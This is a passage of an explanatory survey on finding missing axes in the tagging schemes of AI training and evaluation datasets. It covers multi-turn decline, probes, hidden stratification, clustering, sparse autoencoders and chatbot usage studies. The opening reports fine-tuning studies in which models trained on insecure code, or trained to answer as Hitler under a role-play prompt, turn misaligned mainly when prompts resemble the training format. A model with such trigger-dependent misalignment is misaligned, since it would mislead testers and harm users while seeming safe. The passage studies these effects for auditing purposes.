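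Varied data doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to the standard questions were misaligned, and fewer than 2.1% of GPT-4.1's. But when they told the models to write their answers as Python strings, the rates were 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1, with only 20% insecure code in the training data.

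Both tests covered the same topics and differed only in the required answer format. A developer who tested only ordinary chat might conclude that the helpful conversations had fixed the model.

Training on good data afterwards reduced misalignment more. Wang and colleagues had found that 200 benign examples were enough to suppress misalignment caused by insecure code, but their test questions did not imitate the training data. Dubiński and colleagues used up to 10,000 helpful conversations and then tested GPT-4o with the Python format. The misalignment rate was 0.41%, about ten times the rate without that format, though the absolute difference is small.

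The classroom results in the table above are another example of conditional misalignment. The teaching dataset looked harmless under plain questions, but when the questions mentioned a class, 7–8% of GPT-4.1's answers were misaligned, compared with 0.3% of GPT-4o's. The effect nearly disappeared in GPT-4.1 when the researchers replaced the flawed code written by Anthropic's Claude with flawed code written by GPT-4.1 itself.

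That last result points to another axis, the model that wrote the answers. For the unrequested code, using GPT-4.1's own answers cut misalignment on plain questions from 57.7% to 28.7% in one run and from 35.8% to 26.2% in the other. Few people would expect this from reading the items, so recording which model generated them is worthwhile.

It can be hard to guess which conditions to test. In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4.1 to answer as Hitler under a system prompt that told it to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. The model sometimes also answered as Hitler when the system prompt told it never to adopt unexpected characters. Results varied widely between training runs, but a tester who tried only prompts similar in meaning to the training prompt would have missed some failures.

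### One turn or several

Conversation length is a more everyday example, since a model can fail over several turns without having been trained on harmful data. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) compares single-turn and multi-turn versions of the same tasks, using 600 instructions that were each split into pieces. The instructions cover six kinds of task, including code, maths and summaries.

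In one of the maths problems, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour while two melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long it will take him to have 60. In the split version, a simulated user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then reveals at most one further fact per turn. Both versions contain the same information and would get the same topic tag.

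All 15 models did worse when the information arrived gradually, with an average drop of 39%. When the models received all the pieces at once, as a bulleted list, their scores averaged 95.1% of those for the original instructions, so splitting the instructions had lost little information.

Most of the decline came from inconsistency. The models' best attempts were only 16% worse, but the difference between their good and bad attempts more than doubled. The models tended to guess at missing details, offer a full answer too early, and then rely on that answer even when new facts contradicted it.

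This experiment varies the number of turns, but it also leaves essential facts out of the user's first message, which doesn't happen in every long conversation. In a smaller test with two models, splitting the information over two turns was enough to cause the decline, and more turns made little further difference. A turn count would therefore record only part of what matters, and a separate field for whether the opening request is complete would help.

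Repeating the facts also helped, but only partly. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93.0 with the original instructions and 59.1 with the split ones. When the user restated everything in a final message, it scored 76.6. That message contained all the information, so the model's earlier mistakes seem to have continued to affect its answers.

In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that the decline occurs because models misunderstand what the user wants, not because they lack ability. They report that a method for correcting this misunderstanding reduces the decline. If they are right, unclear intent causes much of the decline that seems to come from conversation length.

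The models in the original study are now old, but later work still finds the decline. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2025) found that GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro kept only about 60% of their single-turn performance over several turns. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (September 2026) found the decline in questions that require combining several facts. It occurred without document retrieval and with every retrieval method, though retrieval improved the answers.

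These test results don show that a lack of multi-turn training data caused the decline. *Found in Conversation* (2026) comes closer to showing this. Its untrained baselines lost at least 31% on a multi-turn maths task, and training on the multi-turn form recovered 75–100% of the loss, as one would expect if the models had seen too few conversations of this kind. The training also made the smallest model somewhat worse at single-turn tasks.

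Adding data doesn't always work. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* reports that supervised fine-tuning with a strong model such as Gemini 2.5 Pro was ineffective. An auditor who finds an empty multi-turn cell may therefore need to consider what good multi-turn examples look like before filling it.

### The cost of leaving out one kind of example

Most of these experiments compare whole datasets or whole tests, but Checkervarty measured what happens when a training set lacks one kind of example. It trained activation probes, which are small classifiers that take a language model's internal activity as input. Probes are far simpler than chat models, so the figures are useful mainly for comparison.

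Each probe had to detect either a high-stakes situation, a reply that could harm someone, or a reply that followed the user's instruction. Checkervarty trained each probe twice, once on a full set of examples and once on the same set without one kind of example, and tested both versions on the kind left out. Scores run from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect ranking. If training on the full set raises a probe's score from 0.60 to 0.90, and training without the relevant kind raises it from 0.60 to 0.80, the probe has kept two-thirds of the gain.

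| What the probe detects | Gain kept, generated examples | Gain kept, real examples |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situation | 95% | 95% |
| Harmful reply | 90% | 76% |
| Reply follows the instruction | 67% | 51% |

These are medians, and individual results vary widely. In one case, the probe did better when trained without the kind of example it was tested on. But the three tasks rank in the same order for generated and real examples, so the differences between tasks are probably genuine.

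The kinds differ along more than one axis. For high-stakes situations, they are chatbot conversations, medical transcriptions, dialogues between doctors and patients, and records of tool calls, which differ in topic, format, number of turns and tool use. For instructions, they are mostly ways of failing, such as refusing a harmless request or contradicting a source, but some also require several turns.

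The experiment therefore measures the effect of leaving an entry out of a mixed list, rather than ignoring a single axis. It comes closest to isolating an axis when the tool-call records are removed, which left probes for high-stakes situations with 68% of their gain on generated data. But the removed records differed from the others in topic as well as in tool use.

The results do show that the effect of the same sort of omission can depend on what a probe is for. Leaving out a whole kind of conversation often makes very little difference when training a probe for high-stakes situations, but it could remove half the benefit when training one for instruction-following.

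For the same reason, evidence about one axis can't be applied to the others. The experiments give good grounds for recording what the user asked for, whether the answer is correct, its format, and how information arrives over a conversation. None of them isolates modality, the user's persona or the user's stance. Researchers also tend to study axes that they already expect to matter, so an axis chosen at random is probably less likely to change a model's behavior than the ones they studied.

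An auditor who suspects a particular axis can copy the design of the teaching control by building two datasets that differ only on that axis, with the same topics and, where possible, the same answers. The auditor should do several training runs on each dataset to compare the difference between datasets with the ordinary variation between runs. The tests should include prompts that resemble the training data as well as general questions, since the model trained on the teaching dataset seemed harmless until a prompt mentioned a class.

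## Finding a missing axis from patterns inside the dataset

An auditor has to think of an axis before building two matched datasets to test it, and patterns in the dataset sometimes suggest one. If the recorded tags captured everything that affects an outcome, items in the same cell would differ on that outcome only by chance. Any non-random pattern within a cell is therefore evidence that the scheme leaves something out.

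A taxonomy may be missing an axis or finer categories on an axis it already has. Some methods are better at finding one than the other, but all of them require someone to read the items.

### Variation that the tags don't explain

Suppose 200 prompts share all their tags, including the topic "medicine", and the assistant refuses 100 of them. An auditor reading them notices that some users state a professional role, such as "I'm an intensive care nurse", and sorts the prompts accordingly:

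| | Refused | Answered |
|---|---|---|
| Role stated | 20 | 80 |
| No role stated | 80 | 20 |

The variance of a yes-or-no outcome is p(1 − p), where p is the share of "yes". Across all 200 prompts, the variance of refusal is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Within each group it is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The user's role therefore explains (0.25 − 0.16) / 0.25, or 36%, of the variance. The entropy of refusal falls from 1 bit to 0.72, an information gain of about 0.28 bits.

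Chance alone would hardly ever produce a 60-point difference. If the role had no effect, two groups of 100 would differ by 14 percentage points or more only about one time in 20. But an auditor who tries 100 irrelevant features should expect about five of them to show a gap that large. A sensible precaution is to look for features in half of the prompts and test them on the other half.

The role might also be a stand-in for another feature, such as technical vocabulary, which professionals may use more. The auditor can check this by adding a role to some prompts and removing it from others, without changing the rest of the wording.

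Residual variation can reveal missing categories as well as missing axes, so the auditor next checks other cells. If stating a role also reduces refusals for law and chemistry, role is probably an axis. If the assistant refuses questions about drug doses but answers questions about diet, the auditor only needs to split the "medicine" category.

This method can find only axes that affect the outcome the auditor measures. Refusal rates, for example, won't reveal an axis that affects only the accuracy of answers, so an auditor should measure several outcomes that matter to the audit.

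### Separating an axis from noise

The role leaves 64% of the variance unexplained, which could come from another axis or just from noise. Noise comes mainly from labellers misjudging whether a reply is a refusal and from models refusing a prompt on one occasion but answering it on another. The auditor can measure labelling noise by asking several labellers to judge the same reply. If the auditor still has access to the model, generating new replies to the same prompt measures how much its behaviour varies.

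Suppose the auditor generates and labels a second reply to each of the 200 prompts. If every prompt had a 50% chance of refusal, the two outcomes would match 50% of the time. If the model always refused the same prompts, they would match 100% of the time. If only the role mattered, each prompt would have a 20% or 80% chance of refusal, and the outcomes would match 0.2² + 0.8² = 68% of the time.

When half of the replies are refusals, the correlation between the two rounds is

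2 × (share of matches) − 1.

This correlation is also the share of the variance that comes from lasting differences between prompts. With 68% matches, it is 0.36, and the role explains all of that, so there would be nothing left to find. With 90% matches, it would be 0.80. The role would still explain only 36% of the variance, so something unrecorded would explain the other 44%.

A consistent label can still be wrong. If a labelling model mistakes every cautious answer for a refusal, it will probably make the same mistake the second time. The auditor should therefore use a different model, or a person, for some of the repeated labels.

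### Outcomes that go together

A second outcome can show that an axis is missing before the auditor has any idea what it is. Suppose the auditor also records whether each of the 200 original replies recommends seeing a doctor:

| Prompts | Refusals that recommend a doctor | Answers that recommend a doctor |
|---|---|---|
| All 200 | 68 of 100 (68%) | 32 of 100 (32%) |
| Role stated | 4 of 20 (20%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |
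| No role stated | 64 of 80 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |

Across the whole cell, refusals are about twice as likely as answers to recommend a doctor. The prompts all have the same tags, so the tags can't explain this. Once the auditor separates the prompts by role, the link between refusing and recommending a doctor disappears.

Statisticians call this "local independence". It means that outcomes are unrelated among items with the same values on the underlying variables:

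p(y₁, y₂, …, yₙ | η) = p(y₁ | η) × p(y₂ | η) × … × p(yₙ | η).

Here the y's are outcomes and η is the underlying variables, which researchers usually can't observe directly. Lazarsfeld and Neil Henry illustrated the idea in 1968 with a sample of 1,000 people. Of those who read one journal, 52% also read another, compared with 28% of those who didn't read the first. The link disappeared when they grouped people by education.

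*AI Cartography* (2026) applies local independence to questions in AI benchmarks. It starts from a model of the abilities behind the questions, then checks each pair of questions for correlation that those abilities don't explain. An auditor could do much the same with tags in place of abilities.

A remaining correlation does not prove that an axis is missing. *The Course Difficulty Analysis Cookbook* (2025), which estimates the difficulty of university courses from students' grades, tested several methods on simulated students. When the students differed in two abilities instead of one, every method left more unexplained correlations. A simple method that doesn't model the second ability left the most, an average of 124 out of 190 pairs of courses, but even two methods that do model it left 46 and 18 pairs.

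The problem is also hard to locate. *Item Response Theory* (2021), a review of statistical models for tests, points out that these checks assume the model is right for all the questions. If one pair of questions fails a check, the fault may lie elsewhere in the model.

Sometimes one outcome causes the other. An assistant might habitually add "please see a doctor" when it refuses, which would link the two outcomes without any missing axis. In the invented example, the link disappears within each group, so habit doesn't explain it.

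Local independence can't show whether to add an axis or more categories. *Dependent Latent Class Models* (2022) explains that dividing items into enough classes always removes the dependence, because eventually every combination of outcomes has its own class. Two yes-or-no outcomes need only four classes, which would fit the data perfectly without explaining it.

*Community detection in subject-subject networks from psychometrics data* (2026) reports that adding classes is nonetheless a common response. For an auditor, this would mean splitting "medicine" into more and more subtopics when the missing axis was the user's role. *Latent Tree Analysis* (2016) describes models with several hidden variables instead of one, which is closer to adding an axis. These models fit the data better because they don't force everything into a single list of classes.

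### Hidden stratification in medical imaging

A missing axis in medical data can hide a model's failures on the patients who most need help. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "hidden stratification" for unrecognised subsets of cases that can affect a model's performance. One of its examples is a model for detecting 14 conditions in chest X-rays, including pneumothorax (collapsed lung).

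A radiologist reviewing the model's mistakes noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The radiologist then labelled which test cases had drains. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking, the model scored 0.94 on cases with a drain and 0.77 on those without. The overall score of 0.87 did not show this difference, partly because 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had drains.

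The model had probably learned to detect the drain used as treatment, so it did worse on untreated patients, who are in much more danger. Whether a patient has a drain is an axis and not a type of collapsed lung, so a more detailed list of diagnoses would not have included it.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this procedure "error auditing". It can reveal both missing axes and missing categories without anyone listing the possibilities in advance. But it depends on a person spotting the pattern, and a rare subset may produce too few mistakes for anyone to notice. An auditor of alignment data could use the procedure by reading, say, 50 failures and 50 successes from one cell.

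In a second procedure, "schema completion", an expert lists the subsets first and then labels the test data. In a set of 643 hip fractures, a model detected 98.1% overall, but only 91.1% of "cervical" fractures and 90.0% of "subtle" ones. The paper puts these labels in one list, although "cervical" is a location and "subtle" describes how visible the fracture is. The counts for subtle, mildly displaced, moderately displaced and severely displaced fractures add up to 643, so those four labels form a separate axis. Schema completion can therefore reveal both axes and categories, but only those the expert thinks of.

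The researchers also tried to find subsets automatically. They took all the test images with one diagnosis and used the k-means algorithm to group those with similar numerical representations in the model's last layer before its output. They then compared groups with high and low error rates. For collapsed lungs, 17% of the high-error group had drains, compared with 84% of the low-error group, so a radiologist comparing them would probably have seen the difference.

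The same method failed on X-rays of bones and joints. The model was much better at recognising abnormal cases with metal hardware, such as screws, than abnormal cases in general, but hardware was about equally common in the high-error group (29%) and the low-error group (26%).

*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) suggests that such clustering can fail because training encourages a network to ignore variation irrelevant to its task. Clusters built from the network's internal representations may therefore not reflect that variation. Recorded patient details can't always reveal it either, because important failures don't always follow the metadata that developers have, as *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes.

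### A second way to group the same texts

Automatic clusters of texts have a similar weakness because they mostly reflect topic, as they did in the WebOrganizer experiments. An auditor who already has topic tags needs a grouping that cuts across them. *Which Clustering Do You Want?* (Dasgupta and Ng, 2014) presents a method that groups the same documents in several ways. It mentions the mood, gender and age of a document's author as possible bases for grouping, but its experiments cover only topic and sentiment.

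Their method starts by measuring how similar each pair of reviews is, which they do by counting the words the two have in common. They leave out the most frequent 1.5% of words. The aim is then to divide the reviews into two groups, A and B, that have little in common with each other, by making this score as small as possible:

NCut(A, B) = cut(A, B) / assoc(A) + cut(A, B) / assoc(B).

The "cut" is the total similarity between reviews in A and reviews in B, and "assoc" is the total similarity between one group's reviews and all the reviews. Suppose assoc is 100 for each group and the cut is 10. The score is then 10/100 + 10/100 = 0.2. Without dividing by assoc, the algorithm could get a very small cut by separating one unusual review from the rest. The division makes that review's term 1, because all of its similarity is with the other group.

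Finding the exact minimum would take too long, so the method uses an approximation:

1. It computes the eigenvectors of a rescaled table of similarities. Each eigenvector gives every review a number, and reviews at opposite ends of the scale belong in different groups. The first eigenvector is useless for grouping, and the second gives approximately the best division. The third gives the best division at right angles to the second, so it tends to reflect a different property of the reviews, and so on up to the fifth.
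2. For each eigenvector, it takes the eighth of the reviews at either end and trains a classifier to tell the two ends apart. It then lists the words that the classifier relies on most.
3. A person reads the lists and chooses the eigenvector that matches the property they want.
4. It divides all the reviews into two groups using that eigenvector.

For book reviews, the word list for one end of the fourth eigenvector includes "loved", "enjoyed" and "excellent", and the list for the other end includes "waste", "bad" and "nothing". All five people who judged the lists agreed that they represented sentiment. Dividing the reviews along this eigenvector matched their true sentiment 69.5% of the time, compared with 58.9% for the second eigenvector and 50% for guessing.

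To see whether they could recover two axes from one dataset, Dasgupta and Ng merged pairs of review collections:

| Reviews merged | Topic accuracy | Sentiment accuracy, using the topic grouping | Sentiment accuracy, using a separate grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films and DVDs | 77.1% | 54.4% | 71.4% |
| Books and DVDs | 77.8% | 52.3% | 68.8% |
| DVDs and electronics | 94.2% | 50.9% | 61.1% |
| Films and kitchen appliances | 99.3% | 50.0% | 59.2% |

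The topic grouping contains almost no information about sentiment, but the separate grouping recovers some of it. This is good evidence that text can contain a second axis that ordinary clustering misses. However, an accuracy of 59% is poor, so an auditor should use such a grouping to get ideas for axes and then label the items properly.

The researchers had also told the judges which property to look for, so an auditor searching for an unknown axis would have a harder task. The auditor can calculate the NMI between each grouping and the existing tags, then read the groupings with the lowest NMI first.

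An eigenvector can also mix two axes. In the merged book and DVD reviews, one eigenvector separated positive DVD reviews from negative book reviews, and another separated negative DVD reviews from positive book reviews. The method is suited to finding axes because it looks for several groupings of the same items. But since it compares items by the words they share, it may miss axes that hardly affect word choice, such as the number of turns in a conversation.

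### Language models that propose the axes

A language model can suggest axes in plain words, which saves the auditor from interpreting word lists. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Organizing Unstructured Image Collections using Natural Language*, built a system of this kind for images, called X-Cluster. It works in two stages:

1. **Proposing criteria.** One model writes a caption for every image. A language model reads the captions together and proposes criteria for grouping them, such as activity, location or mood. It then merges similar criteria and removes those it considers irrelevant.
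2. **Grouping the images.** For each criterion, a model describes every image again with attention to that criterion alone. A language model turns the descriptions into categories at three levels of detail, such as "outdoor", "recreation" and "tennis court", and assigns each image to them.

The system therefore finds axes first and then the categories on each. To test the first stage, Liu and colleagues had people list reasonable criteria for six collections of images, with four to 17 criteria per collection, and measured the share that the system found. The version that used captions found a share about 32 percentage points higher than one that used short tags. In the second stage, the system grouped 61.8% of images correctly on average. The best rival scored 62.0%, but the researchers had given it the criteria and the number of groups.

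The first-stage score doesn't penalise useless suggestions, which is a weakness. The researchers defend this by arguing that the number of reasonable criteria is open-ended. That's fair, but an auditor still has to sort through the suggestions.

X-Cluster was also applied to 1,800 generated portraits of people in nine occupations. Besides gender and race, it proposed hair colour as an axis. One image generator, SDXL, mostly gave chief executives grey hair, while another, DALL-E 3, tended to give them dark hair. Few people checking for bias would have thought to record hair colour. In a study with 54 people, the system's findings about which group dominated agreed with human judgements 72.3% of the time.

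The step that removes irrelevant criteria could discard an axis that an auditor needs. The X-Cluster paper gives "high resolution" as an example of an irrelevant criterion, but resolution could matter in a dataset for training a model to read blurry photos. Captions can also lose information. If an auditor adapted X-Cluster to conversations and summarised each one first, the summaries might omit the number of turns or the tools available. The auditor could reduce both problems by keeping the list of rejected criteria and giving the model the full conversations.

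Löwe and Silcock (2026), in *Agentic Clustering*, use a group of language-model agents to build a taxonomy of texts. A coordinating agent decides which of five others to call at each step:

- Proposers read samples of the texts and draft categories.
- A synthesizer merges the drafts into one taxonomy.
- An auditor tries to place texts that the others haven't seen.
- An investigator looks into specific problems, such as two categories that overlap.
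- A critic checks the whole taxonomy for gaps, overlaps and uneven levels of detail.

Löwe and Silcock tested the system on seven collections of texts with known categories. They measured how well its groups matched those categories using the adjusted Rand index, which is about 0 for random groups and 1 for a perfect match. The system's average was 47% higher than that of the best earlier method. Removing the auditor, investigator and critic lowered the average by only 0.01, so most of the benefit came from the proposers and the synthesizer.

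These agents are better at finding missing categories than missing axes. The auditor agent looks for texts that fit badly, but a missing axis doesn't make texts fit badly. The system also produces one taxonomy per run. A user can ask it to group texts by a particular property, such as the type of problem a customer reports, but the user has to name that property.

An auditor could ask several proposers to group the data on different bases, then compare their drafts before merging them. Löwe and Silcock already vary the instructions, telling some proposers to group by action and others by object, for example. But the synthesizer then combines everything into one taxonomy, which risks creating a mixed list like the one in the metro kiosk test.

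The system also scored only 0.08 on Reddit comments that people had labelled by emotion, and no other method in the comparison scored above 0.06. As in the experiments with reviews, emotion was much harder to recover than topic, so a stance axis could easily go unnoticed.

### Features from inside a language model

Candidate axes can also come from a sparse autoencoder, the tool Wang and colleagues used to find their "toxic persona". A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, most of which are hard to interpret individually. The autoencoder is a small network that learns to convert this list into a much longer one, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then to reconstruct the original from it. The non-zero entries are the features active in that text. A language model can label a feature based on the texts that activate it, for example as "the assistant explains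 its limitations".

Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, used these features, which they call concepts, to look for gaps in tests. For every item, they added up how strongly each concept was active and divided by the length of the text. They then defined

coverage of a concept = its total activation in the dataset / the average total activation of all concepts.

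If the average total is 10 and the concept "politely declining" has a total of 2, its coverage is 0.2. A concept counts as missing if its coverage is close to zero.

An analysis of ten benchmarks using Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, found 314 concepts missing from all ten. These included the assistant explaining why it needs more information and explaining its limitations. An auditor who had recorded only topics would probably have missed both gaps. A test suite in which the model never needs to ask for more information could hide its tendency to guess at missing details.

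Most gaps in a single benchmark aren't a problem. Nine of the ten benchmarks lacked at least 30% of the concepts, which is expected because each covers a narrow subject. Bohacek and colleagues therefore used another language model to pick out the missing concepts that seemed relevant to a benchmark's purpose. The resulting list is manageable, but it depends on that model's judgement.

They also calculated how well Llama did on each concept, using

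score for a concept = Σ (score on item × activation on item) / Σ (activation on item).

Suppose a concept has an activation of 0.1 on a question that the model gets right and 0.3 on one that it gets wrong. Its score is 0.1 / 0.4, or 25%. The method resembles error auditing, except that the autoencoder supplies the candidate patterns. The lowest-scoring concepts included politely rejecting inappropriate requests. The score measures how well the model answered benchmark questions on which the concept was active, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean the model is bad at rejecting requests.

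The method mostly finds individual categories, and the auditor has to work out which axes they belong to. For example, "declining", "asking for more information" and "explaining limitations" could all be values on a response-type axis. Others describe topics or punctuation, so the raw list mixes many axes.

The labels can also mislead. Llama 3.1 8B handles only text, yet one of its low-scoring concepts had a label about adjusting the contrast of images. Tutorials and scripts about photo editing activated the concept. An auditor who trusted the label might have recorded images as a modality when the concept reflected a topic.

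The scores barely changed when the researchers repeated the analysis 100 times, leaving out a random 20% of the items each time. This shows that the scores don't depend on a few items, but the labels could still be wrong. Retraining an autoencoder can also produce different concepts, and a single concept can combine several ideas. Dividing by length is also a drawback for an audit because it removes much of the difference between short and long conversations.

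An auditor could adapt the method to preference pairs by subtracting each concept's activation in the rejected reply from its activation in the preferred one. Both replies answer the same prompt, so the prompt's topic could not explain a difference. If a concept such as "agreeing with the user" were consistently stronger in the preferred replies, the assistant's stance would be worth adding to the scheme as an axis.

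### Axes that never vary in the dataset

All these methods rely on differences between items, so they can't detect an unrecorded axis on which every item has the same value. In the dataset of 1,000 single-turn conversations, for example, the number of turns can't explain why the assistant refuses some requests and answers others, create a correlation between two outcomes, or separate the conversations into groups.

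The trace fades gradually as an axis becomes more uniform. In the example of medical prompts, the variance that the user's role explains is

q(1 − q)d²,

where q is the share of users who state a role and d is the difference in refusal rates between those who do and those who don't. With q = 0.5 and d = 0.6, this gives 0.09, or 36% of the total variance. If only 1% of users stated a role and the refusal rates stayed the same, it would be about 0.0036, or roughly 2% of the total. In a set of 200 prompts, only two would state a role, and an auditor would have almost no chance of noticing the pattern. If nobody stated a role, the explained variance would be exactly zero.

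Sparse autoencoders and language models sometimes seem to get around this limit. The autoencoder could identify 314 missing concepts because it had learned them from other text. In the X-Cluster experiments, the language model often proposed suit as a criterion from a single image of a playing card. One card has only one suit, so the idea came from what the model had already learned about cards.

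In the same way, an auditor might give a language model 1,000 single-turn conversations and get back a suggestion to record the number of turns. The auditor should take the suggestion seriously, but needs outside evidence to check it, such as records of how people use the model.

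## Finding a missing axis by looking outside the dataset

To notice an axis that never varies in the dataset, an auditor needs at least one outside item with a different value on that axis, or someone else's record that such items exist.

If a share p of real conversations have a value that the dataset lacks, a random sample of n conversations will include at least one of them with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

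If p is 5%, 60 conversations give a 95% chance, but if p is 1%, the auditor needs about 300 for the same chance. Reading 300 conversations would take perhaps two days, and the auditor would still have to notice the difference.

Outside material can also fail to vary on the missing axis. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) covers a million conversations with the assistant Claude and a million records from Anthropic's API, which other companies' software uses to send requests to Claude. Each API record is one prompt and one response, because the requests arrive without metadata linking them to earlier ones. An auditor who compared a single-turn dataset with these records would find one turn in every record of both, even though some of the API records come from the middle of longer exchanges.

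### What usage studies record

Researchers who study how people use chatbots have already chosen which attributes of each conversation to record, and those attributes are candidate axes.

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that three topics (practical guidance, seeking information and writing) made up nearly 80% of conversations. The study drew on 1.5 million conversations, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*. Separately from topic, the study sorts messages into Asking, Doing and Expressing. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) defines Asking as seeking information or advice, Doing as requesting a task, and Expressing as doing neither.

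"Can my landlord keep my deposit?" is Asking, while "Write to my landlord and ask for my deposit back" is Doing. Both are about law, so a dataset could have plenty of legal items and no requests for a letter.

A later paper with the same main title, *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), covers India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. It records purpose (work, coursework or personal), topic, language and the Asking–Doing–Expressing label separately. The last label was hard to apply, with a classifier kappa of 0.55, and only 35% of the items the classifier labelled Expressing belonged there. Labels this unreliable can suggest an axis, but they aren't accurate enough for an auditor to use in deciding what share of a dataset should be Expressing.

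Anthropic's Economic Index shows how a scheme can gain axes over time. It already recorded the work task behind each conversation and whether the user delegated the task or collaborated on it. In January 2026, Appel and colleagues added five measures: the task's complexity and purpose, the skills involved, how much autonomy Claude had, and whether the task succeeded.

They had noticed that one task label could cover very different work. "Debugging", for example, could mean fixing a small error or reorganising a whole codebase. They measured autonomy separately from delegation because a user who types "Translate this paragraph into French" delegates the whole task but leaves Claude few decisions to make.

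The new measures give this picture of two kinds of request:

| Measure | All conversations | Software development | Everyday personal tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time a person would need without AI | 3.1 hours | 3.3 hours | 1.8 hours |
| Education needed to understand the prompt | 12.2 years | 13.8 years | 9.1 years |
| Share that is for work | 46% | 64% | 17% |
| Claude's autonomy, from 1 to 5 | 3.4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
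| Share that succeeds | 67% | 61% | 78% |

The work row shows that a conversation's topic doesn't determine its purpose. The uncertainty about whether a conversation is for work is 0.995 bits across all conversations and still 0.94 bits among software requests, so knowing that a conversation is about software hardly helps predict whether it is for work. Purpose therefore meets the entropy condition for a missing axis in a scheme that records only topic. Labelling errors probably account for some of that uncertainty.

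Claude estimated all these values, including whether it had succeeded. Appel and colleagues compared the new classifiers with a human researcher's judgements on a small set of transcripts and discarded those that did badly. They claim only that the remaining nine are "directionally accurate", which is enough for finding candidate axes.

In the March 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) found that people who had been using Claude longer were more likely to get successful responses. The marketing news site PPC Land reports that the difference remained after Anthropic controlled for task type, model, country and purpose. An auditor looks for this kind of residual variation inside a dataset, but here the explanation came from account records, and nobody could have worked it out from the text alone.

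Anthropic's explanation is that people learn better habits. Alternatively, people who get poor answers may stop using Claude, leaving a more successful group of long-term users. Either way, a dataset collected entirely from new users could differ from real use in a way its tags wouldn't show.

For the June 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) added a label for what each conversation produces, such as an explanation, a document or an app, partly because many sessions were now long tasks done by agents and chat transcripts no longer captured how people used Claude. The label showed that producing a blog post or article typically took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat and in Cowork, a product for longer tasks, but only one human prompt in Claude Code, a tool built mainly for programmers.

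An auditor who recorded only topic and output would give both kinds of session the same tags. The product used is therefore a candidate axis, as is length. Claude also had more autonomy in Claude Code, by 0.37 points on the five-point scale. People use more capable models there, but the gap was still 0.26 points when Anthropic compared only sessions using its Sonnet model.

The wrong usage study can mislead an auditor. National Review reports that 4.2% of ChatGPT messages were about programming, whereas Appel and colleagues put 34% of Claude conversations under computer and mathematical tasks. The definitions differ, but hardly enough to explain an eightfold gap. The audit should use a study of the product most similar to the one the model is for.

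The timing of a usage sample also affects the comparison. The January report used a single week in November. In the June data, tax-related conversations were eight times as common on 14 April as on an average day in May, and personal use rose from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. A dataset compared with a sample from one November week could seem to have too many tax questions.

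### Comparing two schemes

An auditor without access to real conversations can compare the dataset's scheme with another one by writing down the fields of both, matching them by meaning, and listing those that appear in only one. Matching by name is unreliable because "difficulty" in one scheme and "time a person would need" in another may be nearly the same axis, while two fields called "intent" may record different things.

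Here is part of such a comparison, between the fields that Djuhera and colleagues used for Tulu and SmolTalk and those of a 2026 audit of safety data in three languages:

| Axis | Tulu and SmolTalk | Three-language audit |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Yes | Yes |
| Safety or type of harm | Yes | Yes |
| Single-turn or multi-turn | Yes | Yes, within a format field |
| Task category | Yes | No |
| Difficulty | Yes | No |
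| Script | No | Yes |
| Mixing of languages in one text | No | Yes |
| Whether people wrote, translated or generated the text | No | Yes |
| Review by a native speaker | No | Yes |

Each "No" is something for the auditor to consider, and some are easy to settle. Script probably matters little in a dataset that is nearly all English. How the text was produced looks like a more promising axis for Tulu, because in the experiments on insecure code, the choice of model used to write the answers affected the results.

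Comparing two schemes can reveal only what at least one of them records. Schemes built for the same purpose tend to leave out the same things, so it helps to choose one from a different field. A documentation template, which is a list of questions for a dataset's makers to answer, is useful for the same reason. Its questions often cover where the data came from and who checked it, which an auditor usually can't learn by reading the items.

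### Twenty-five slices in three languages

*Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru, 2026) examined 21 resources in Hausa, Swahili and French, using a scheme that grew as it was applied. The audit assessed each language in a dataset separately as a "slice", which gave 25 slices: seven in Hausa, ten in Swahili and eight in French.

In AfriHate, a collection of labelled social media posts, agreement between the labellers (kappa) was 0.75 for Hausa and 0.55 for Swahili. A single figure for the whole collection would have hidden this difference, which was a good reason to separate the languages.

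Their list of fields developed in three stages:

1. They wrote a first draft based on *Datasheets for Datasets*, a documentation template from 2021.
2. They applied the draft to the data and added fields that this first pass had shown to be important.
3. After an early review, they added more fields about where the text came from and whether other people could obtain and use it.

The result had 31 fields. Neither the template nor the researchers' first ideas were enough, so an auditor should expect to revise a scheme after trying it on real data.

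Native review has its own field because it turned out to be independent of authorship. TukaBench's Hausa prompts were machine-translated from English, and native speakers then edited them. In another dataset, LSR, a single author wrote the Hausa prompts directly in Hausa, but no native speaker reviewed them. A field that recorded only "native" or "translated" would make LSR look better and omit the native review that only TukaBench had.

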